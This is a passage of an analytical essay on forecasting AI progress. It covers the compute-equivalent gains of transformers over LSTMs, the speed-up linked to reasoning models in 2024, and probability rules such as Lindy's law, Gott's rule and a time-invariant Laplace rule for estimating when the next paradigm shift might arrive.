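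AI has made faster progress at running experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem and measured how much computing power each needed to reach a given result. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores show no such acceleration. But the models didn't have to choose the problem, which may be the harder part. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

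When experiments are quick and need little compute, experts may have less need to pick the winning idea in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the result to improve the next attempt. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

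A judge with 77 percent accuracy would rank 2,300 papers ahead of the winner. If each idea could be tested in half an hour on one chip, 48 chips could test them all in about a day. That would be little compute for finding ideas that work at small scale, but the tests would not show which of them keep improving at a much larger scale.

AI is therefore more likely to speed up the arrival of the next technique than to help anyone identify it years ahead. Even if a laboratory had an AI that could identify the technique, outsiders would get little warning, because the laboratory would start building on it immediately.

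## How much a paradigm shift changes the pace

Forecasters can extend the existing trend without knowing what the next technique will be, but their forecasts could be badly wrong if paradigm shifts change the pace of progress. Two shifts have left enough data to check whether they do: the move from recurrent networks to transformers in 2017 and the move to reasoning models in 2024.

### Ideas measured in computing power

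Researchers often measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method takes 10²⁰ training operations to reach a certain error and the new one takes 10¹⁹, the gain is 10.

A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of computing power, f(C). The old method with computing power C does as well as the new method with C/f(C).

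Scaling laws determine the shape of this function. Suppose that the old method's error is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β). Here a and b set the height of the two curves, while α and β, both exponents, set how steeply they fall. "Error" means only the part that a better model could remove, because some of any text is unpredictable. The two methods perform equally well when

aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

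and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.1, a design that lowers the error by a tenth has a gain of about 2.9. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with C, and below some level of computing power the new method does worse than the old one.

"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) suggested that better architectures lower a model's error without changing how fast it falls as training data grows. If that were true of the transformer, adopting it would have lowered error once, by the same proportion at every scale, and further scaling would have reduced error at the same rate as before.

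### Many small improvements and a large one

Gundlach and colleagues first studied small improvements to language models. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same error. Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each processing step rather than after it reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking word positions by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5 percent difference.

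The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch from the LSTM, suggests that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small size, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four components that changed after 2017, the product is a 3.55-fold gain, but changing all four together produced only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Removing one part therefore makes that part look more important than it was.

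They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes on the same web text: modern transformers, "retro" transformers with 2017-style components, and LSTMs. The exponents of the two transformer families were close, at 0.093 and 0.089. The LSTM's was 0.067, so its error fell more slowly as computing power grew.

With these exponents, 1 − α/β is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power therefore multiplies the transformer's gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. At an error of 3.4, the gain is 7.9. Lowering the LSTM's error to 2.5 takes roughly a hundred times more computing power, so the gain at that error should be about 7.9 × 1.9², or 29, the figure Gundlach and colleagues report. They also extended the curves to the much larger training runs of 2017 and 2023.

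| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Error of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Error of 2.5 | 29 |
| Computing levels of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 |
| Computing levels of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 |

The exponents also give a rough estimate of how much the transformer changed the pace. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the removable error falls by about 9 percent a year with LSTMs and about 12 percent with transformers. This evidence suggests that switching to transformers lowered the error once, then made it fall more than a third faster for as long as computing power kept growing.

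A change in how developers divided computing power between model size and training text also had a growing advantage, without a new architecture. Under Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, developers with ten times more computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this correction gave a 3.7-fold advantage at 2023 computing levels, although they don't know how many developers had followed the older advice.

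All the other improvements they counted came to a factor of 2.6, and the total was a factor of about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. The total is about 3.5 tenfold steps, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 3.1 of them, or 88 percent.

Much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from one or two inventions whose benefits grow with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only a few parts of the network to process each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, which the researchers assume are always half as efficient. A forecaster who treats algorithmic progress as independent of computing power would predict far too much progress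 if computing power stopped growing.

### How firm the numbers are

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the bigger transformer of 2017. The curves fit the measurements very well, but the 2023 estimates extend them to about a hundred thousand times more computing power. With the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, the total of 3,360 falls to 485 if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is 25 percent smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25 percent larger. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in both cases.

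The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM after finding that two layers did worse at every size they tried. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Google's improved LSTM system of 2018 also used attention, so a comparison with a plain LSTM can't separate the benefit of attention from the benefit of dropping recurrence.

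Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the transformer's gain from published results instead of new experiments. They collected test scores for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size, training data and date. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In their formula a model with N parameters, published t years after a reference date, performs like an older one with

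N · e^(gt)

parameters, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. A similar term applies to data. By their estimate, the computing power needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Between 2014 and 2023 that adds up to a factor of about 22,000.

They estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. This is far below 77 or 352, but their formula assumes the transformer lowers the error by the same proportion at every size, so it can't capture an advantage that grows with size. They also tried versions in which the exponents could change, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. The published results are too noisy to show whether the advantage is constant or growing.

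Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77-fold gain with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues quote the 60-fold figure as an example from an earlier study of English-to-French translation, so it doesn't confirm the language-modelling result.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also used translation results, and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the operation counts in the 2017 transformer paper. But both ends of this range compare a transformer with an ensemble of Facebook's convolutional networks, and training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network. The base transformer's gain over single networks in English-to-German translation was at least 3- to 7-fold, which more fairly reflects what people could see in 2017.

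### Why a large advantage can look small

Suppose a laboratory tests two ideas with 10¹⁸ operations each. Idea A needs half as much computing power as the current method at any scale, a gain of 2. Idea B needs twice as much in this test, a gain of 0.5, but its gain grows with scale as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. The laboratory would keep A and drop B. At 10²⁵ operations, A's gain would still be 2, while B's would be about 45.

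Sanderson and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small GPT-style models at two sizes. Methods they had classed as helpful at any scale produced a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and the larger ones only slightly worse. This fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that these methods would help at larger scales, because they didn't help at either size tested.

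The transformer was an easier case than idea B because it already did well at the sizes people used in 2017, though nobody could see how fast its advantage would grow. Researchers can now estimate that growth by training a new design at several sizes and comparing its rate of improvement with that of older designs. But each additional size takes more compute, and a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the prediction when it is extended over several tenfold increases in size.

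Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another reason to think that such methods don't go undiscovered for long. As laboratories use more computing power, a method like idea B becomes easier to notice, because even a clumsy version of it beats a carefully tuned rival. At today's scale, for example, a badly built transformer would easily outperform an LSTM. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, the gain from it would have been about 350-fold, compared with 77-fold in 2017, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures.

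This supports the view that the long-run pace depends more on computing power than on the date of any one discovery, since a discovery that comes late partly makes up for the delay. But it assumes that laboratories would have spent as much on LSTMs as they did on transformers. LSTMs run inefficiently on modern chips, and investors may not have paid to scale a method that gave smaller returns. Ho and colleagues also say that the transformer may have been a convenient way to use more computing power, in which case 7.2 understates its importance.

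Forethought also thinks the 88 percent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but two other studies that Forethought cites found that the gain grows with scale. Their estimates of its size differ, with one study finding a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

### Was there a break in 2017?

If the transformer brought a 77-fold gain when it arrived, an exponent of 0.093 implies that the removable error should have dropped by about a third for the same computing power. Such a drop is hard to find in the benchmark record.

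In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated how AI would improve. Christiano expected mostly continuous progress, and Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump. One reader of the debate looked up scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text long used to test how well models predict the next word. Progress had been roughly smooth since at least 2014, and it continued at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers appeared. The reader said progress might have been faster after 2017, but the data went back only to about 2013, so there was little earlier progress to compare it with.

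Ho and colleagues tested for a break in the pace of progress by splitting their data at the start of a given year and estimating the rate of improvement separately for each side. They did this for each year from 2016 to 2020. Splitting at 2017 produced a "very pronounced" difference, with faster progress afterwards, while the other years produced only slight ones. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, because only the 2017 split showed a large difference, but they add that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes. The timing also doesn't fit well with the transformer as the cause. The earliest GPT-type transformer in their data dates from 2018, so a split at 2018 should have shown the break at least as clearly.

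Progress can look smooth even when a new method brings a large gain, if researchers switch to it soon after it pulls ahead. Its advantage is still small then, and most of the gain arrives gradually as models grow. Another reader made roughly this argument about a graph in which LSTMs stop improving at around 100 million parameters while transformers continue. Researchers had not yet spent years working with LSTMs far beyond that size, so switching to transformers did not bring a large gain all at once. The reader agreed that progress would jump suddenly if people were already doing research with 10³⁰ operations, using methods that had stalled at 10²⁵, when someone found a replacement. Whether progress is gradual or sudden therefore depends partly on how long the field keeps scaling a method that has stopped working well.

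A third commenter objected to the benchmark itself, because GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank. The objection is fair, and the benchmark's smooth curve is not good evidence about the pace of capability gains. The evidence does support a moderate change in the pace of error reduction after 2017, though the change is hard to see in noisy data.

### Jumps in other technologies

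AI has had too few shifts to show how often progress jumps, so researchers have looked at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each advance by how many years early it came relative to the past trend. If a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, the advance came 95 years early, because the past trend would have taken 100 years to reach 800.

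AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight. 32 percent of the trends contained at least one jump of this size, but AI Impacts had picked trends in which it expected jumps, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate 8 percent.

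Progress looks smooth in the AI cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Chess programs' ratings never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't make a jump that large either, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images in the 2012 contest, while every other team mislabelled at least 25 percent, but this put it only a few years ahead of a trend that was two years old. Grace cautions that two AI trends are a very small sample.

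Ten years is also a coarse threshold for a field that changes this fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress, which is far below the threshold in AI Impacts' study but would matter a great deal in a five-year forecast.

Grace found that, of fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, fourteen had a jump at the same time as one of those changes. Before 1987, for example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new ceramic then raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate would have, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, forecasters who see a jump should also raise their estimate of the pace that follows.

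Some of the jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes improved steadily for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles broke the military record in the same way in 1957. Grace points out that someone who had watched rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast that jump. The equivalent in AI would be to track how quickly rival designs improve with scale while they are still behind. This would require laboratories to publish measurements at several sizes, which they have good commercial reasons not to do.

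### The speed-up of 2024

The shift to reasoning models came with a clearer change of pace than the transformer did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the length of tasks AI systems can finish, as measured by the evaluation group METR, has grown faster since October 2024, but this acceleration was smaller, at 40 percent.

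A series can look as if it has sped up simply because of where someone chose to divide it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process.

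Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's series (on a logarithmic scale) and a set of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate. Its later figures, with data up to the summer of 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

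The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives some reason to think that the new training method caused the acceleration. It tests models on unusual programming tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools, and progress on it did not speed up. This would be expected if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, because laboratories had aimed it at mathematics and ordinary programming, where a computer can check the answers, and had paid little attention to tasks like these. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

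The dates are harder to reconcile with that explanation. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. The estimate could easily be off by several months, but models without reasoning also seem to have improved faster in 2024. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the next eleven. The early scores are rough (GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130), so the contrast may be exaggerated, but it still suggests that something besides reasoning contributed to the acceleration.

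Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. Over the same few months, laboratories also did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power when answering. To predict whether the next shift will have a similar effect, a forecaster would need to know which of these changes mattered most, and the benchmark data can't separate them.

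In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst argued that the speed-up may be temporary. Laboratories had spent little on the new training methods before 2024, so they could quickly increase that spending many times over. Once that spending makes up a large share of their budgets, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. Popst also rejected the explanation that AI was already speeding up its own development, because the acceleration began at least eighteen months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help.

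No slowdown had appeared by mid-2026. The best score rose by about 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which is still 15 points a year. But this doesn't settle whether Popst's argument is right, because AI was helping with research by then. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at one laboratory had about doubled. That help could hide a decline in reinforcement learning's contribution.

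Whatever the cause, forecasts that relied on the older trend would have been too low. In April 2024 the best model scored 127.6. Extending the trend of 8 points a year from there gives a score of about 145 in June 2026. The actual score was 162.5, and the best model had passed 145 by April 2025, fourteen months earlier than forecast.

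## Estimating when the next shift will come

A forecaster who had known in April 2024 that reasoning models were five months away could have allowed for faster progress in the forecast. Nobody can know such a date in advance, but even a rough probability would help. Brooks chose the years for his "next big thing" by judgement. Others have used formulas, which at least make it easy to see how they got their answer.

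### The Lindy rule

In May 2026, Scott Alexander used one such formula in Astral Codex Ten to answer people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He was willing to grant that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he didn't think this implied a long delay.

He relied on the Lindy rule, the estimate that something which has lasted a given time has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine more years. In general, if a technique has lasted T years, the rule gives the chance that it ends within the next x years as

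x / (x + T)

With T = 9, the chance of a shift within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. Alexander did the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. For another change that large, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five. He pointed out that people who think LLMs are sufficient for AGI expect it in about the same three to five years.

Different versions of the Lindy rule can give quite different forecasts from the same age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, applies the rule to the average remaining life instead of the median. If the average remaining life equals the present age T, the chance of an end within x years is 1 − (T/(T + x))². For the transformer, which is nine years old, that gives a 44 percent chance of an end within three years and a median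 wait of less than four years. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because a few extremely long lifetimes dominate it.

### Gott and the random moment

Alexander's version matches a rule that the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott thought of it while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, according to a *New Yorker* story quoted in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). The wall was eight years old, and Gott had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special time, so there was an even chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of that life had passed, the wall had 24 years left, and if three quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months left. It came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

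The formula also assumes that we are observing the technique at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A technique that has lasted T years will end within the next x years only if that fraction is at least T/(T + x), which has a probability of x/(x + T).

Gott's rule gives a 95 percent range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of the rule. Of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his first paper on it appeared, 40 had closed by 2007, all within the range. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, the rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one undecided. The ranges are very well calibrated but extremely wide. For the transformer, which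 is nine years old, the range runs from twelve more weeks to 351 more years.

The tests also covered everything in a category on one arbitrary date, as the rule requires. Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Someone who applied it to the transformer in June 2018, when the transformer was a year old, would have had a similar problem. The rule would have given an even chance of a replacement within a year, and only a one in nine chance that the transformer would last until mid-2026. The year 2026 isn't a random moment either, since people are asking about the transformer's replacement partly because some of them think it is close to its limits. If they are right, the rule overestimates the wait.

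Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objected that Gott's prediction doesn't follow, under probability theory, from the assumption that he is observing something at a random moment in its lifetime. A forecaster also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities she gave to different lifetimes before she learned the present age. Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150, which nobody would believe, because people know how long human beings live. If an excited atom's decay rate is known, its age doesn't help predict when it will decay, because its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has lasted.

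Gott replied that the rule is for people who have no idea how long such things last, and he agreed that better data give better forecasts. His example was Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper came out. The rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295, and adding the constitutional limits and the chances of re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out.

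### Counting several shifts

The transformer also has predecessors, and a forecaster can use them. Suppose that shifts arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in the next x years is then e^(−λx). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster starts by giving each possible value a weight of 1/λ. This choice treats a rate of one shift per year and a rate of one per century even-handedly, and it gives the same answer whether she counts in years or months. If she has seen n shifts in T years, she multiplies each weight by λⁿe^(−λT), which favours the rates that fit the record. Averaging e^(−λx) over the new weights gives (T/(T + x))ⁿ, so the chance of at least one shift is

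1 − (T/(T + x))ⁿ

When n = 1, this reduces to the Lindy rule. It also explains why age matters for the transformer but not for the atom, whose decay rate is known. We don't know the rate of paradigm shifts, so each year without one makes a low rate more likely.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derived the formula to fix a fault in Laplace's rule of succession, which needs a count of trials. AI booms are easy enough to count as trials, but a stretch of time has no natural division into trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If a seismologist treats the decade as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will also be quiet. If she treats it as ten one-year trials, the chance is 52 percent. The new formula doesn't depend on how she divides the time.

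It does depend heavily on which shifts she counts. The table below applies it in 2026 to five lists.

| Shifts counted | Number | Years covered | Chance of another within three years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based systems, machine learning, deep learning and the transformer, since 1957 | 4 | 69 | 16% | 13 years |
| All six of Alexander's landmarks, with the first dated to 1957 | 6 | 69 | 23% | 8 years |
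| The transformer alone, since 2017 | 1 | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
| Deep learning and the transformer, since 2010 | 2 | 16 | 29% | 7 years |
| Alexander's last four landmarks, since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 50% | 3 years |

The top and bottom rows both contain four shifts, but the top row gives a 16 percent chance and the bottom row gives 50 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they count different kinds of shift over different periods. The top row counts changes in what most researchers built on, starting from the early days of the field. The bottom row starts with deep learning and includes human feedback and reasoning models, which left the transformer in place. Its 50 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance of another change like those two, but it is much too high for the chance that the transformer will be replaced.

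The start date in the bottom row also creates a bias, because a period that begins with a shift is certain to contain one. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving that first shift out of the count, but they then add an imaginary one so that the formula still works when only one event is on record, and the two adjustments cancel out. In a worked example with three Chilean earthquakes, they leave out the first without adding an imaginary one, and use an exponent of 2. Treating Alexander's last four landmarks the same way lowers the chance from 50 to 40 percent. For a forecaster who fixed the period without looking at the dates, Sevilla and Erdil advise adding one to the count, which would raise the chance to 58 percent. These choices about the prior change the estimate noticeably, but less than the choice of list does.

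Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives probabilities that are too high when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes Laplace's rule on the same grounds for events that have never happened, because it gives such an event a 50 percent chance at the first step. New AI techniques have appeared before, but none has led to AGI. The percentages in the table are therefore chances of another shift, and they would be chances of AGI only if the next shift were certain to be enough. If AGI needs two changes as large as the transformer, the same model gives about a 6 percent chance that both will happen within three years.

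### Is the rate constant?

Alexander's landmarks, which date from the 1950s, 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, seem to be coming faster. If shifts came at a constant rate, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that at least four of the last five would fall within the most recent sixteen years. That figure overstates the evidence because the sixteen-year period was chosen to fit the dates, but the pattern is still striking.

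The acceleration could be real, or it could come from the way people make such lists. Alexander traces the ancestors of today's language models, so his list has no entries between 1967 and 2010, although most researchers moved first to expert systems and then to statistical learning during that period. Small recent changes are also easier to remember than small old ones. A historian writing in 2060 may well leave out the entries for 2022 and 2024, and without them there is little evidence of acceleration.

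A better reason to expect a faster rate is that more people are looking for new paradigms. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that although ideas get harder to find as a field ages, the field usually gains researchers too, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and he expects AI systems to add to the effort, he thinks the Lindy rule gives an upper limit on the wait for the next paradigm.

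*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years and is expensive. But the paper also estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better chips (1.5-fold), more spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold). At that rate, a laboratory whose AI could do a researcher's job could run 18 times as many copies of it after about fifteen months.

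They add that this applies only to the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers still have to run experiments. This matters for paradigm shifts because small tests can't show which idea will perform best at large scale, and large tests need the same chips that laboratories use to train and run their current models.

In the formula, doubling the future rate of shifts has the same effect as doubling the number of years ahead. It raises the chance of a shift within three years from 25 to 40 percent when the estimate is based on the transformer alone, and from 16 to 28 percent when it is based on the four shifts since 1957. Halving the rate instead lowers the original chances to 14 and 8 percent. Even with the rate doubled, the four shifts since 1957 give a much lower chance than Alexander's last four landmarks do with no acceleration. Forecasters may therefore disagree about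 the next shift mostly because they disagree about what counts as a shift.

### Could success slow the next shift?

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, give another reason to expect a slower rate. They quote an estimate that research productivity across the economy has halved roughly every thirteen years, so effort must grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep ideas coming at the same pace. Economists usually explain this decline by saying the remaining ideas are harder to find. Lu and colleagues argue that a field can also make its next breakthrough harder by crowding into the current one. They say new techniques combine existing ideas, and a field in which everyone works on the same technique has fewer different ideas to combine.

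To measure crowding, they collected 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 and took from each abstract ten keywords that were frequent there but rare in other abstracts. For each year they then calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all the uses. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year of the transformer, and rose to 0.33 by 2025. AlexNet had no comparable effect in 2012. Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer science papers also grew, from 40 to more than 55 percent.

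The narrowing is probably real, but the measure covers all of computer science. It would rise if database and network researchers moved into AI, even if AI researchers were trying as many different techniques as before. More people would then be searching for a new AI technique.

Lu and colleagues also followed researchers who moved between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 54 percent of 918,862 moves ended in AI. This is a smaller shift toward AI than it may seem, because up to half of all moves would end there even if as many people left AI as joined it. The typical mover was mid-career and fairly well established.

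Lu and colleagues' evidence that ideas are running out comes from counting nouns. A noun counts as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The share of new nouns rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then fell each time. They fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of living nouns in each cycle, and found that the number eventually dropped slightly below the curve in the AlexNet cycle and far below it in the transformer cycle. They say the number has already begun to bend downwards in the LLM period, but that they need more years of data to be sure.

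Nouns are a poor stand-in for techniques. Computer scientists used the words "attention" and "transformer" long before 2017, so this method would probably have missed the most important new idea of that year. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead, which helps. The curve is a bigger problem because it has six adjustable parameters, and the cycle from AlexNet to the transformer (2012 to 2017) gives only about six yearly data points. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points, so the comparison between the two declines is weak. The paper's results for AI itself are more encouraging than its headline result, because AI gained more new nouns than other fields after each breakthrough and lost fewer old ones.

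Peer reviewers' declining confidence is another possible sign of strain. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Less confident reviewers might be slower to recognise an unusual idea. However, only one conference has data for the whole period, and data for most of the others start in 2023 or 2024, so part of the fall may reflect the changing mix of conferences.

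None of these measures shows shifts arriving more slowly. Lu and colleagues count three breakthroughs in fourteen years (AlexNet, the transformer and large language models), and the third came after attention had started to narrow. On that count, the formula gives a 44 percent chance of another within three years. Their argument is about the supply of ideas for later breakthroughs, so any slowdown might appear only after a delay. For now, the argument is a reason to be less sure that more researchers will mean faster shifts, but there is too little evidence to lower the estimated rate by a particular amount.

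### Forecasting past a shift

Estimating when the next shift will come helps predict the pace of progress only if forecasters can also say something about what happens afterwards. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that anyone can. They consider a paradigm shift as one way AI might go from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts, and they call forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous".

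They use "paradigm shift" strictly. They class much longer memory, learning after release and internal models of the world as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. A true shift would be something like a new architecture or training procedure, perhaps running on analogue or brain-like chips. This standard excludes human feedback and reasoning models. Counting only deep learning and the transformer as shifts gives a 29 percent chance of another within three years.

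They are pessimistic because nobody knows how much data, energy or computing power an undiscovered technique will need. A trend that relates computing power to capability describes the techniques that produced it, and a new technique might follow a different curve. Alexander, by contrast, expects a successor to continue from where language models stall, at about the same rate.

Genewein and colleagues seem too pessimistic about part of the forecast. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, through every commonly listed change of technique. They also describe algorithmic efficiency as improving steadily over the last decade, which includes the move to transformers. A shift would therefore leave some existing trends useful, and would mainly make it harder to predict how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce.

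Alexander has to assume three things about that relationship. Laboratories must already have a suitable successor among existing proposals, which is plausible, since both the transformer and deep learning grew out of published work. They must be able to identify it within months, which is harder if its advantage appears only at large scale. It must also run well on the chips they own. Alexander argues that a new technique would not need the five years that separated the transformer from ChatGPT, because most of that time went into scaling up and the computing power now exists. Genewein and colleagues note that laboratories may recognise a new paradigm only after scaling it up, which could take a lot of extra work and money if existing hardware and software don't suit it.

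Alexander's claim that progress would continue at the same rate has some support, though the two shifts with good measurements both increased the pace. According to Gundlach and colleagues, error fell about a third faster with transformers than it would have with LSTMs, and Epoch AI's capability index rose nearly twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. In both cases, however, the old technique was still improving when the new one arrived, whereas Alexander describes a successor that arrives because the old technique has stalled. The closest precedent for that is expert systems, which stalled in the late 1980s, more than twenty years before AlexNet. A gap that long seems unlikely now, because the field is far larger and richer and other kinds of machine learning made progress in between. Still, the main historical case of a stall doesn't support expecting a successor within a few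 months.

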